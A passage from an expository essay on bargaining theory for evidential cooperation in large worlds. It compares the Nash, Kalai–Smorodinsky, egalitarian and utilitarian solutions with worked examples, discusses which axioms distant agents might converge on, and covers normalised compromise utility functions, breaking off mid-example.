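Kalai and Smorodinsky objected to independence because it allows a player's utility to fall when the feasible set grows in that player's favor. In their example, the feasible set first has the corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 0). The set is symmetric, so the Nash solution gives Carol and Dan 0.75 each. The set then grows, and its corners become (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.7) and (1, 0). Dan can now get more than before at every level of utility for Carol between 0 and 1. When Carol gets 0.9, for instance, his maximum rises from 0.3 to 0.73. Yet the Nash solution moves to (1, 0.7), where the product of the two utilities is largest, and Dan's utility falls from 0.75 to 0.7.

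*Individual monotonicity* rules this out. It requires that an agent not lose when the feasible set grows in its favour. With two agents, the set grows in one agent's favour when it expands while the other's largest possible gain stays the same. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies the axiom, and in the example it raises both agents from 0.75 to about 0.77. Kalai and Smorodinsky proved that it is the only rule that satisfies individual monotonicity, Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance.

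The proof of their theorem is much like Nash's, except that the symmetric set goes inside the feasible set. In the original problem, dividing Carol's utilities by 12 and Dan's by 4 makes each agent's largest gain 1 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome (0.6, 0.6). The smaller set with corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0) is symmetric, so symmetry and Pareto optimality select (0.6, 0.6) there. The full set contains this smaller set and has the same largest gains, so by monotonicity each agent must get at least 0.6, and (0.6, 0.6) is the only feasible outcome that gives both of them that much.

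The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives up independence to satisfy monotonicity. Suppose Carol and Dan discover that she can never get more than 7.2. This removes the part of the frontier beyond (7.2, 2.4), which nobody would have chosen. Carol's largest possible gain falls from 12 to 7.2, so the rule now requires x/7.2 = y/4. This line meets the frontier at about (5.68, 3.16). Carol loses about 1.5, although the old outcome of (7.2, 2.4) is still available. The Nash solution remains at (6, 3).

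Whether this is a fault depends on whether outcomes that nobody will choose can support a claim. Defenders of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would say that Carol gives up much more by settling for 7.2 if she could have had 12, while defenders of independence would say that 12 was never a real option because Dan would have got nothing from it. Independence also helps agents who cannot communicate. If Dan wrongly believes that Carol's limit is 7.2, they still calculate the same Nash solution but different Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions.

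No rule can satisfy both independence and monotonicity along with Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance, because the Nash solution is the only rule that combines independence with the other three, and it is not monotonic. The egalitarian solution satisfies both but gives up scale invariance. It also satisfies the stricter axiom of *strong monotonicity*, under which no agent loses when the feasible set grows in any way. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does not, since Dan drops from 3.16 to 2.4 when Carol's limit rises from 7.2 to 12. Kalai proved in 1977 that the egalitarian solution is the only rule that combines strong monotonicity with symmetry, weak Pareto optimality and *translation invariance*, which makes the zero of each agent's scale irrelevant but not the unit.

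| Axiom | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual rationality | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Pareto optimality | yes | with two agents | weak form only | yes |
| Scale invariance | yes | yes | no | no |
| Anonymity | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Individual monotonicity | no | yes | yes | no |

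### More than two agents

The Nash solution extends easily to larger groups, where it maximises the product of everyone's gains. Nash's axioms still characterise it, but Treutlein is especially drawn to *multilateral stability*, an alternative to the independence axiom that Terje Lensberg proposed in 1988. It requires that if some agents' utilities are fixed and the others bargain again over what remains, the rule gives those others the same utilities as before. Lensberg proved that the Nash solution is the only rule that satisfies this axiom together with Pareto optimality, scale invariance and anonymity.

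Suppose that Carol, Dan and Eve divide 3 units of utility, that Dan can use at most 1.5 of them, and that everyone gets 0 without an agreement. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their utilities, which gives each of them 1. If Eve takes her 1 and leaves, Carol and Dan have 2 units to divide, and the Nash solution again gives them 1 each. Under the Nash solution, the shares of those who remain never change when someone leaves with their share, because with Eve's utility fixed, maximizing the product for all three also maximizes it for Carol and Dan. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each person 40% of the most they could get, which is 1.2 for Carol, 0.6 for Dan and 1.2 for Eve. If Eve leaves with her 1.2, Carol's maximum falls from 3 to 1.8 while Dan's is still 1.5. The rule now gives Carol about 0.98 and Dan about 0.82, so Dan would want to reopen the agreement.

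A more basic problem with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is that it is not always Pareto optimal when there are more than two agents. Roth showed this in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games*, along with the stronger result that no Pareto-optimal rule for larger groups has all the other properties that characterise the solution for two agents. Suppose that either Carol or Dan can get 1, or they can toss a coin for it, and that Eve can get 1 in either case. Each agent's largest possible gain is 1, so the rule requires equal utilities. Carol and Dan cannot both get more than 0.5, so the rule gives Eve only 0.5 too, although she could get 1 without making either of them worse off.

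Treutlein cites a set of axioms by Karos, Muto and Rachmilevitch (2018) that characterises the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution for any number of agents. By Roth's result, Pareto optimality can belong to this set only in a weaker form or for a narrower class of problems. In addition to the shared axioms, they need three more:

- Individual monotonicity, which for larger groups protects an agent when the feasible set grows and everyone else's largest possible gain stays the same.
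- A restricted form of independence, which applies only if removing outcomes reduces everyone's largest possible gain in the same proportion. Limiting Carol to 9.6 and Dan to 3.2 in the original problem takes a fifth off both maximums, and the outcome stays at (7.2, 2.4). Limiting Carol alone changes the ratio between the maximums, so the axiom does not apply.
- Midpoint domination, which guarantees each of n agents at least 1/n of its largest possible gain. The agents could achieve this much by drawing lots for who gets their favourite outcome. For Carol and Dan it means at least 6 and 2. The egalitarian solution gives Carol only 4 and the utilitarian solution gives Dan nothing, but the Nash solution passes.

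Treutlein considers these axioms much more contrived than those for the Nash solution. He also gives an example in which the two solutions treat shared aims differently. Two agents want exactly the same thing, a third wants something else, and they have one unit of extra utility to divide between the two aims. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives half to each aim. The Nash solution maximises g × g × (1 − g), where g is the amount for the shared aim, so it gives that aim two thirds. Treutlein thinks two thirds is right, because three agents with three different aims would each get a third. Someone who thinks aims deserve equal shares, however many agents hold them, would prefer the equal split.

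### A second route to the Nash solution

The axioms describe an acceptable outcome but not how anyone reaches it. Nash thought theorists should also model the negotiation as a game and look for its equilibria. The best-known model is Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 game of alternating offers. One player proposes an outcome, and the other accepts it or makes a counteroffer. Delay hurts both players, either because they are impatient or because the talks may break down after each refusal. Rubinstein showed that the game has only one *subgame perfect equilibrium*, a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other at every stage, so that neither player relies on threats they would not carry out.

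Suppose Carol and Dan play this game, and the talks continue after each refusal with probability δ. If the talks break down, both get 0. In equilibrium, each offers the other just enough that refusing would gain them nothing. Carol's offer gives Dan δ times what he would get from his own next offer, and Dan's offer does the same for her. If δ is at least 1/2, then on the frontier y = 6 − x/2 Carol proposes 12/(1 + δ) for herself and 6δ/(1 + δ) for Dan, while Dan proposes 12δ/(1 + δ) for her and 6/(1 + δ) for himself.

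With a 20% chance of breakdown, δ is 0.8. Carol would propose (6.67, 2.67) and Dan would propose (5.33, 3.33). The other player accepts the first offer immediately, so whoever goes first has an advantage. Each offer gives the player receiving it δ times what that player would get from their own offer, so the two offers have the same product, 17.8, and lie on either side of the outcome with the largest product. With a 1% chance of breakdown, Carol proposes (6.03, 2.98), and as the chance approaches zero both offers approach (6, 3). Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky proved in 1986 that the equilibrium approaches the Nash solution in general. A player who is more impatient than the other has less bargaining power and gets less.

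This result supports the Nash solution without assuming independence. Other games support other rules. Kıbrıs mentions one by Hervé Moulin (1984) that leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. *Nash Demand Game and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution* describes two variants of a game in which players state their demands. In one, the equilibrium is the Nash solution. In the other, the range of solutions depends on the probability of a breakdown, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome is the most robust equilibrium. Treutlein still finds more support of this kind for the Nash solution. But distant agents make no offers and face no breakdown, so he can only hope that bargaining without causal contact would lead to similar results.

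### What Alice and Bob should spend

For Alice and Bob, who have 10 and 5 units to spend, efficient terms have both spend the same amount on Bob's aims, because his returns diminish separately on each outlay. If they spend T units on him in total, Alice's utility is 15 − T and Bob's is 2√T. The disagreement point is (10, √10), so the Nash solution maximises

(5 − T)(2√T − √10).

Setting the derivative to zero gives a quadratic equation in √T, 3T − √10·√T − 5 = 0, whose positive solution is √T ≈ 1.92, or T ≈ 3.69. Alice and Bob therefore each spend about 1.85 on Bob, which leaves 8.15 of Alice's units and 3.15 of Bob's for Alice's aims. Bob's utility is about 3.84, though rounding the amounts to two decimals first gives 3.85.

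Treutlein calculates only the Nash solution, but the other three follow from the same formulas.

| Solution | Alice spends on Bob | Bob spends on Alice | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1.85 | 3.15 | 11.31 | 3.84 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 1.85 | 3.15 | 11.30 | 3.85 |
| Egalitarian | 2.05 | 2.95 | 10.89 | 4.05 |
| Utilitarian | 0.50 | 4.50 | 14.00 | 2.00 |

Alice could gain at most 2.5 and Bob at most 1.31, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them about 52% of their maximum gain. Each agent's utility is within 0.01 of what the Nash solution gives, so Alice and Bob would lose almost nothing if one used the Nash solution and the other used Kalai–Smorodinsky. The rules differ much more for Carol and Dan because their frontier has a sharp corner.

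The utilitarian solution gives Bob 2, well below the 3.16 he gets by keeping everything, so he has no reason to take part. If he measures his utility in hundredths, the equal-gains solution gives him only 3.19 in the original units and raises Alice to 12.46. With the same change of units, the utilitarian solution has both of them spend everything on Bob, leaving Alice with nothing.

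## Which axioms could very different agents be expected to accept?

Suppose Carol thinks the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the fairest rule but is nearly sure that Dan will use the Nash solution. She has a reason to use the Nash solution too, because a mismatch could leave them both worse off. Whether an axiom is right is therefore a different question from whether an agent can expect others to use it. Treutlein mostly addresses the first question. He calls an axiom plausible or appealing, then assumes that agents similar to him will agree.

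This assumption is weakest when the choice of principle affects who gets more. In *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, the economist Nalebuff describes a negotiation between his company and a partner 2,000 times its size. The partner could buy ingredients so cheaply that a deal would save $5 million. It asked for 80% of the savings, arguing that money mattered much less to it, so $4 million would give it about as much utility as $1 million would give the smaller company. Nalebuff's side replied that if money mattered so little to the partner, it could easily give up 80%. Both sides appealed to equality, the partner to equal gains and Nalebuff's side to equal sacrifices.

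Agents in ECL have some protection against this. If an agent picks the principle that suits it best, that is evidence that similar agents are doing the same, in which case they will end up with incompatible terms. This gives them a reason to avoid self-serving principles, but they still need to know which principle the others will use.

### What would everyone answer?

Andrew Critch's *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026) separates the two questions by defining the "Schelling version" of any multiple-choice question for any population. The Schelling version asks which answer would be most common if the members replied separately and it were common knowledge that all of them were trying to give the most common answer. For example, if someone asks you whether Asia is big, you might wonder what they are comparing it with, but you would say yes if you had to match the answers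 of many other people. Carol could likewise answer "Kalai–Smorodinsky" when asked for the best rule and "Nash" when asked for the Schelling version.

Critch argues that large populations can make matching easier. Suppose people must guess where to meet in Paris, and walking there is a nuisance. The most popular guess is easier to predict in a larger group, so more people think the walk is worthwhile, which makes the guess even safer. This only works if one option already stands out. Critch expects most people to think of the Eiffel Tower, but a commenter who had lived in Paris for most of their life thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame.

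Critch then extends the population to every plausible kind of civilisation. These civilisations share no landmarks and have to rely on very general reasoning, but he thinks some moral questions would still have focal answers. His main example is whether stealing is good or bad, other things being equal. A civilisation will find it hard to plan or grow if its parts constantly have to guard their resources against one another. This argument against stealing is short and general, while the case for "stealing is good" needs contrived assumptions. Agents would notice the difference, expect others to notice it, and answer "bad". Critch does not claim that they all refrain from stealing, or even that they all disapprove of it. By the same reasoning, he expects them to call mutually beneficial trade good.

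One commenter objected that "stealing is bad" may be obvious only to creatures in circumstances like ours. Programmers routinely shut down AI coding agents that have gone wrong and take back their resources. In a civilisation of countless agents serving one central intelligence, this might happen all the time without anyone seeing a moral issue in it. Critch replied that he was describing what agents would answer if they were all trying to match on this question, and was not claiming that they actually are. Another commenter thought that a civilisation that robs only outsiders would find the question badly framed and would want to ask separately about insiders and outsiders. Critch replied that groups are themselves members of larger systems, and that theft between groups damages those systems just as theft within a group damages the group.

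This reply saves his claim but makes it less useful for ECL, where the agents do have to look for the same thing. Bargaining has an advantage over stealing here, because any agent that takes ECL seriously already believes that others have different aims and that it has to choose terms. It will therefore face the question whatever its home civilisation is like, but it might not frame the question as economists do. A civilisation whose members all want the same things could have an excellent theory of joint planning but no theory of bargaining, and so no textbook account of the Nash solution.

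Critch's questions also have only two answers, so one must be more common unless there is an exact tie. There are infinitely many bargaining rules, and even the most popular might have few users. It seems easier to ask whether most agents would accept each axiom, but the answers may be inconsistent. Most agents could accept independence, monotonicity and the other axioms, even though no rule satisfies all of them.

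### What makes a rule easy to converge on?

Treutlein asks for a simple rule, which partly means one that is short to state. "Maximise the product of the gains" is about as short as "give everyone the same fraction of the most they could gain", and "let everyone gain equally" is shorter than either. But a focal rule must also give a unique answer from information that all the agents have. Equal gains doesn't do this when the agents have no common scale for measuring gains, and the weighted Nash solutions don't until somebody supplies the weights.

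It also helps if the rule follows from few axioms, because two agents searching for a rule can diverge at each one. If 90% of agents accept any given axiom, and their opinions about different axioms are unrelated, about 66% accept every axiom in a set of four, but only about 48% accept every axiom in a set of seven.

Having several independent derivations makes agreement on a rule more likely, because agents who reject one may still accept another. The Nash solution can be derived from axioms, from the game of alternating offers, and from an exchange rate between utilities. Suppose Carol and Dan look for an exchange rate at which a single outcome gives them equal gains and the largest possible total. If one of Dan's units is worth two of Carol's, every point on their frontier, y = 6 − x/2, has a total value of 12 in Carol's units, and no feasible outcome has more. At (6, 3), Carol's 6 units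 are worth the same as Dan's 3. At any other exchange rate, the largest total lies at one end of the frontier, where their gains are unequal. In general, the Nash solution is the only outcome that gives equal gains and the largest total at some exchange rate. An egalitarian and a utilitarian could therefore both accept it if neither insisted on a particular exchange rate.

These routes to the Nash solution may be less independent than they look, because theorists who already know the solution can look for new arguments that lead to it. Rubinstein's game is still good evidence because its rules don't involve products of gains.

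Finally, the rule should be easy to discover early. An agent that stops searching once it finds a satisfactory rule will use that rule, even if it would have preferred another.

### Axioms that follow from the purpose of a compromise

Individual rationality is the safest axiom, since agents who expect to lose from a compromise will not take part. Treutlein applies this even to agents who choose their policies before they learn their own circumstances, who must expect to gain given the beliefs they have at that stage. The axiom also covers altruists who give things up for others, because an agent's utility already includes everything it cares about. But agents can accept the axiom and still disagree about the disagreement point, in which case they will also disagree about which outcomes the axiom allows.

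Pareto optimality is nearly as safe. Treutlein argues that a compromise should not leave possible gains unused. Concern about equality doesn't seem to be a reason to reject the axiom. Suppose a change helps Carol but not Dan, making them less equal. If Dan minds the inequality, his utility falls, so the change is not a Pareto improvement. If he doesn't mind, it is hard to see which of the two agents would object.

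Both axioms do well on Critch's test because each has a short, general argument for it and no equally simple argument against it. But they do little to narrow the choice of solution, since every point on Carol and Dan's frontier satisfies both.

### Scale invariance and anonymity

Scale invariance is more controversial, because some people think utilities can be compared between agents. If utility measures something real, such as the intensity of pleasure, then its units have meaning, and a rule that ignores them discards information. Human bargainers in experiments also often compare their payoffs when they can see them.

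Even so, agents who reject the axiom may have to act as if they accepted it. To compare utilities, distant agents would need to agree on a scale, and they have no common experience to base one on. Even a shared scale might not be enough. In Nalebuff's negotiation, both companies agreed that a dollar mattered less to the larger one, but they drew opposite conclusions from this. So agents can expect others to use a scale-invariant rule even if many of them believe that utilities are comparable in principle.

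Anonymity has a similar status. Treutlein regrets that it ignores agents' contributions. The obvious remedy is a weighted Nash solution, but agents would then have to agree on how to measure contributions. Alice has twice Bob's resources, which suggests giving her a weight of 2/3. She would then get 11.70 and Bob 3.63, compared with 11.31 and 3.84 under equal weights. But if contributions are measured by what each agent spends on the other, Bob contributes more, since under the Nash solution he spends 3.15 on Alice and she spends 1.85 on him. Equal weights are focal because no particular alternative is obvious, which is also why proportional shares are focal in Schelling's tax puzzle.

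Two agents who accept these four axioms agree on a large class of problems. If the frontier is a straight line that ends where one agent or the other gains nothing, they can rescale their utilities so that it runs from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The problem is then symmetric, so each agent must get half of its largest possible gain. Nalebuff points out that the conflict between gains and sacrifices also disappears in this case. A fifth axiom matters only if the frontier bends. Alice and Bob's frontier is nearly straight, so the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions almost coincide for them.

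### Gains or sacrifices?

The most disputed choice is between independence and monotonicity. Each has a short argument in its favor, and most people would probably accept either axiom if they heard it alone.

Nalebuff adds a difficulty for agents who choose independence. Nash measured gains from the disagreement point, but his axioms lead to a different solution if one instead measures what each agent gives up compared with its ideal outcome.

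In Nalebuff's example, Abe and Bea divide a serving of broccoli. Bea wants all of it, while Abe wants only two thirds. Each values every bit equally up to that limit, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If Abe also wanted the full serving, their possible gains would be symmetric after rescaling, and each would get half. Half is still available when Abe wants only two thirds, so by independence each still gets half.

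When the problem is described in terms of sacrifices, it starts from the point where each agent gets what they want. The efficient bargains run from Abe's favourite, where he has two thirds and Bea has one third, to Bea's favourite, where she has everything. Nalebuff makes the problem symmetric by adding outcomes that involve even larger sacrifices. Symmetry then selects the midpoint between the two favourites, and by independence this remains the choice when the added outcomes are removed. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the same whether the problem is described in terms of gains or sacrifices, because two agents who receive the same fraction of their ideal also give up the same fraction.

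| Method | Abe's share | Bea's share |
|---|---|---|
| Nash's axioms applied to gains | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| Nash's axioms applied to sacrifices | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Nalebuff sees no good theoretical reason to put gains before sacrifices, and as a matter of fairness he may be right. But gains have an advantage for agents who need to guess what others will do. They are measured from the disagreement point, which can happen, while sacrifices are measured from the point at which everyone gets their ideal, which usually can't.

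The ideal point is also harder to define. Nalebuff counts only outcomes that leave the other party no worse off than under disagreement, and says that this restriction does not change Nash's solution. It does change the sacrifices and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Treutlein defines an agent's ideal as its best payoff in the whole feasible set. Alice's ideal is then for both agents to spend everything on her, which doubles her largest possible gain from 2.5 to 5. Bob's rises from 1.31 to 4.47. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution then gives Alice 10.96 instead of 11.30 and Bob 4.02 instead of 3.85. Two agents who both chose this rule could therefore still fail to match if they defined the ideal point differently.

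### The case for Nash over Kalai–Smorodinsky

Treutlein gives several reasons to expect the Nash solution to be focal. The first is that its axioms are simpler. This is true for groups of more than two agents, which are what matters in ECL. There, the Nash solution needs only one axiom beyond the shared ones, while the set Treutlein cites for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution adds three. It is not true for two agents, where each rule needs only one axiom that the other violates. Simplicity also depends partly on presentation. Treutlein admits that multilateral stability is intuitive as a picture but quite technical as a formula, and midpoint domination, one of the axioms he finds contrived, only requires that nobody do worse than by drawing lots.

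A stronger argument is that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can violate Pareto optimality in larger groups. Agents are much more likely to agree that this is a defect than to agree about independence. They could repair the rule by handing out any gains that leave nobody worse off, but the repaired rule would be longer, and they would also have to agree on the repair.

Treutlein also points to the larger number of negotiation models that lead to the Nash solution. Such models could affect which rule distant agents think of, even though these agents do not negotiate. Civilisations whose members haggle with one another may be used to outcomes near the Nash solution, and their theorists may have worked out why. Treutlein cites Oesterheld (2019) as a sign that results about ordinary bargaining might carry over.

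Treutlein's last piece of evidence is a count of papers. He searched Google Scholar for the names of the two solutions, and for combinations such as "Nash bargaining noncooperative", and consistently found more than ten times as many papers for Nash. The second kind of search is biased towards Nash, because papers on non-cooperative games often mention Nash equilibria even when they don't discuss his bargaining solution. Treutlein concedes that Nash is more famous and that his solution was published first, so later authors may have followed earlier ones.

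He answers that a rule as simple as maximising a product would probably come first elsewhere too. The number of papers cannot show this. If economists had started with the other rule, which Raiffa described only three years after Nash published his, it might now have the larger literature. Human history is a single observation, because the ten thousand papers build on one another and are not independent discoveries. It is still some evidence for agents who resemble humans closely enough for ECL to apply to them.

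### Agents with the same aim

Treutlein's remaining objection to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution concerns fairness. In his example, players 1 and 2 share one aim and player 3 has another. Without a compromise, players 1 and 2 each have 2 units of utility and player 3 has 1. Cooperation adds 1 unit, which the players can divide between the two aims.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the shared aim half of this unit, which leads to utilities of (2.5, 2.5, 1.5). Treutlein objects that players 1 and 2 then get only half "even though there are two of them". The Nash solution gives the shared aim two thirds, which leads to utilities of about (2.67, 2.67, 1.33). Treutlein prints the last figure as 2.3, which must be a slip, since player 3 would then gain more than the whole surplus.

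His point is clearer in a variation where players 1 and 2 have different aims, but each values a unit spent on the other's aim at r times a unit spent on its own. The Nash solution gives the pair two thirds of the surplus between them, whatever r is. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them 2/(3 + r), which falls as their aims converge, from two thirds when the aims are unrelated to half when they are identical. A defender of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would reply that the two players need less because each benefits from whatever the other gets.

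But if every additional agent counts, agents have an incentive to create more agents. If player 3 could turn itself into two players with the same aim and no additional resources, the Nash solution would raise that aim's share from one third to one half. With 18 such players, the share would be 90%. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, adding copies would not change the aim's share.

The temptation to multiply is weaker in ECL, because an agent that makes copies of itself may get evidence that agents with other aims are doing the same. If all three players double their numbers, the shared aim still gets two thirds, and everyone has spent resources on copies. An agent therefore has little reason to multiply if its decision is evidence about agents with *other* aims. If its decision is correlated only with those of agents who share its aim, it still gains by multiplying. Treutlein reports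 a similar argument by Oesterheld about moral advocacy, in which an agent that promotes its own values gets evidence that others are promoting theirs, so the efforts may cancel out.

Agents may also be numerous for reasons unrelated to bargaining, so they have to agree on what counts as a player. Treutlein's more general model treats each universe as one player, inhabited by one civilisation. In that model, a civilisation of a thousand people would have the same weight as one of ten billion. If every person were a player, the larger civilisation could have ten million times the weight. The axioms take the list of players as given, so agents who accept every axiom could still apply the Nash solution to different lists.

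## Could the agents add up normalised utilities instead?

Before Treutlein turned to bargaining theory to settle the terms, Oesterheld had proposed that all cooperators adopt the same *compromise utility function*, a weighted sum of everybody's utilities. Each would then do whatever increases that sum most in its own part of the universe.

Oesterheld introduces the problem with a game in which three players with closely correlated reasoning can send each other cake but cannot talk. Player 1 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry, player 2 likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla, and player 3 likes both equally. Player 1 has one cake of each flavour, player 2 has three vanilla cakes and player 3 has one strawberry cake. Everyone would gain if player 1 ended up with one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, player 2 with one strawberry cake and player 3 with two vanilla cakes. If a cake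 of a player's less preferred flavour is worth 1, their utilities would rise from 3, 3 and 1 to 5, 4 and 2. But infinitely many other divisions would also benefit everyone, and a player who sends some strawberry cake to player 2 can hardly tell how much vanilla to expect in return. Oesterheld thinks players can more easily judge what adopting a particular sum of utilities indicates about the others.

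Once the agents use the same weighted sum of utilities, each can maximise it separately. Suppose Alice and Bob both count one unit of Bob's utility as worth 1.92 units of Alice's. Alice chooses the amount a that maximises (10 − a) + 1.92√(2a), which is about 1.85. Bob chooses the amount b that maximises b + 1.92√(2(5 − b)), which is about 3.15. They arrive at the Nash solution, although neither needs to know the other's resources. If they had counted the two units equally, they would have arrived at the utilitarian solution.

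This works because their utilities are *additively separable*, meaning that each agent's utility is a sum of separate contributions from each place. Oesterheld thinks this is a natural assumption for agents who cannot affect one another, but there are exceptions. For example, someone might want a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to exist somewhere in the universe but see no value in a second one. A shared sum also doesn't settle who should look for the proof. Oesterheld illustrates this with a game in which twenty people may reply to a letter, and each person who replies wins $1 billion if exactly five do. The sum of their winnings is largest when exactly five reply, but this doesn't determine which five. If nothing distinguishes the players, their best strategy is for each to reply with probability 1/4, which succeeds about 20% of the time.

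### Harsanyi's theorem

The argument for using a sum at all comes from a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that the agents and the compromise all rank gambles by expected utility. It also assumes that if every agent likes one gamble at least as much as another, the compromise ranks it at least as high. The compromise utility function must then be a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, with no negative weights. (Harsanyi's own proof contained an error, which later authors repaired.)

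If two gambles give every agent the same expected utility, the compromise must rank them equally, so its value can depend only on the agents' expected utilities. A coin toss between two gambles gives each agent the average of its expected utilities from the two, and the compromise's value for the coin toss must likewise be the average of its values for the two gambles. The compromise's value must therefore be a weighted sum of the agents' expected utilities, plus a constant.

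The theorem barely restricts the weights. An agent could give its own utility a weight of 1 and everyone else's a weight of 0 without violating either assumption.

One can also question whether a compromise needs to rank gambles by expected utility. The product that the Nash solution maximises does not rank them this way. For Carol and Dan, (12, 0) and (0, 4) both have a product of zero, but a coin toss between them gives expected utilities of (6, 2), with a product of 12. No expected-utility ranking can place a coin toss above both of its possible results. Departing from expected utility matters if the agents want one consistent ranking for all their later decisions, but it matters less if they only have to select one outcome or policy, which is all a bargaining solution does.

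The two proposals are closely related, because every outcome on the Pareto frontier of a convex feasible set maximises some weighted sum of utilities. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* therefore classes the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions as "collective" normalisations, in contrast to "individual" ones, which set the scale of each utility function separately. So Treutlein and Oesterheld differ mainly over whether to choose the outcome first and derive the weights from it, or to choose the weights first and accept the resulting outcome.

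### Why everyone needs the same weights

Oesterheld argues that agents lose possible gains if each gives its own utility extra weight, as each might be tempted to do. Suppose two agents in symmetrical positions can each take 1 for themselves or give the other 1.5. If both count their own utility double, each takes the 1, whereas with equal weights both give and each gets 1.5. Oesterheld believed that all biased weights lead to outcomes below the Pareto frontier but had no proof.

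Treutlein gives a result for a large class of cases, those in which utilities are additively separable. If all agents maximise a sum of utilities with the same positive weights, the outcome lies on the Pareto frontier. If any two agents use different weights, the outcome lies below the frontier, as long as the set of utilities each agent can produce has a smooth boundary. Weights that differ only by a common factor count as the same.

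This is because agents with different weights exchange utilities at different rates. In the earlier mismatch, Alice spends 1.25 on Bob and Bob spends 2.5 on himself. At these amounts, another unit of utility for Bob takes about 1.58 units of resource if Alice provides it and 2.24 if Bob does. If Alice spends 0.1 more on Bob's aims and Bob moves 0.1 from his own aims to hers, Alice's utility stays the same, while Bob gains 0.062 from her spending and loses 0.045 from his. They can keep making such swaps until their rates are equal.

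The proof needs smooth boundaries because at a corner, the same action can be best for a whole range of weights. Straight frontiers cause a different problem. On Carol and Dan's frontier, every point has the same total at one ratio of weights, and at any other ratio the largest total is at one end. So no weighted sum selects only the Nash outcome of (6, 3).

The cake game has the same problem. Whatever the weights, the sum is largest when each flavour goes entirely to the player with the highest weighted utility from it. With two flavours and three players, at least one player gets no cake unless there is a tie, in which case maximising the sum doesn't determine the division. Oesterheld concludes that no choice of weights reliably benefits all three players if they already know who owns what.

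### How to set the weights

Harsanyi proposed giving everyone equal weight, but the result then depends on the units used for each agent's utility. A common remedy is *range normalisation*, which rescales every utility function so that its worst outcome gets 0 and its best gets 1.

Oesterheld objects that some agents would have no reason to accept adding up normalised utilities. If a millionaire and a beggar with different aims get equal weight, the millionaire devotes half of her resources to the beggar's aims and receives little in return. The method can also favour one agent when both have equal resources. Suppose there are 100 possible outcomes. One agent scores half of them at 1 and half at 0, while another scores one at 1, one at 0 and the other 98 at 0.5. Both agents' utilities range from 0 to 1, but most decisions change only the first agent's utility, so maximising the sum nearly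 always gives that agent what it wants.

*Variance normalisation* corrects for this by giving every utility function the same variance (the average squared distance from its mean). In this example, it multiplies the second agent's weight relative to the first's by about seven. The main argument for the method comes from MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord's *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020). They write mostly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is true and wants to give theories an "equal say" if she finds them equally likely.

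They make "equal say" precise in two ways. A theory that scores all options equally has no influence on a decision, so one can measure a theory's influence by its distance from such a flat scoring. With the scores as coordinates, the straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, so equal influence requires equal variance. Other distance measures lead to other methods, including range normalisation.

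Their other argument borrows the idea of voting power. If the person becomes very slightly more confident in one theory, she should expect her decisions to be better by that theory's standards. Variance normalisation is the only method that makes this expected improvement the same for every theory. Treutlein summarises the result as giving everyone the same chance of changing the decision, but MacAskill and colleagues show that equalising that chance leads to a different method, which equalises the average difference between two options. They prefer variance normalisation because it also takes into account how much is at stake when a theory changes the decision.

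Adding up normalised utilities can give agents equal influence without making each of them better off. This matters in ECL because an agent can refuse to take part, whereas a person who is unsure between moral theories has to decide somehow. Even for moral uncertainty, the choice of method is unsettled. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, apply a version of the Nash solution to the problem and leave open whether it is better than adding up normalised scores.

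Oesterheld treats variance normalisation as a promising line of research. His own criterion is that the compromise should give everyone the same expected gain, which again requires a scale for comparing gains. If the agents use the weights in the sum as that scale, his criterion leads to the Nash solution, by the earlier argument about exchange rates. For Alice and Bob the rate is 1.92, so Bob's gain of 0.68 is worth 1.31 of Alice's units, which equals her own gain.

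### A compromise that one agent would refuse

Treutlein rejects variance normalisation because it can leave an agent worse off than it would be without a compromise. In his example, two agents each choose between options A and B.

| Agent 1 chooses | Agent 2 chooses | Agent 1's utility | Agent 2's utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | B | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| B | A | −1 | 3 | 2 |
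| B | B | −4 | 2 | −2 |

Without a compromise, both agents choose A, since A is better for each of them whatever the other does, and both get 0. Treutlein treats the four outcomes as equally likely when he calculates the variances, which are the same for both agents. Normalising therefore doesn't change their relative weights, and the largest sum is at (−1, 3). Agent 1 would refuse this compromise because it would get −1 instead of 0.

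In this example, agent 1 can never get more than 0, so no compromise could benefit it. Treutlein's model excludes such cases by assuming that everyone can gain, but the problem also arises when that assumption holds. Suppose agent 1 can give up 1 to provide agent 2 with 3, and agent 2 can give up 1 either to provide agent 1 with 2 or to make agent 1 lose 10. Each can also do nothing. If both help, they get (1, 2), so both gain.

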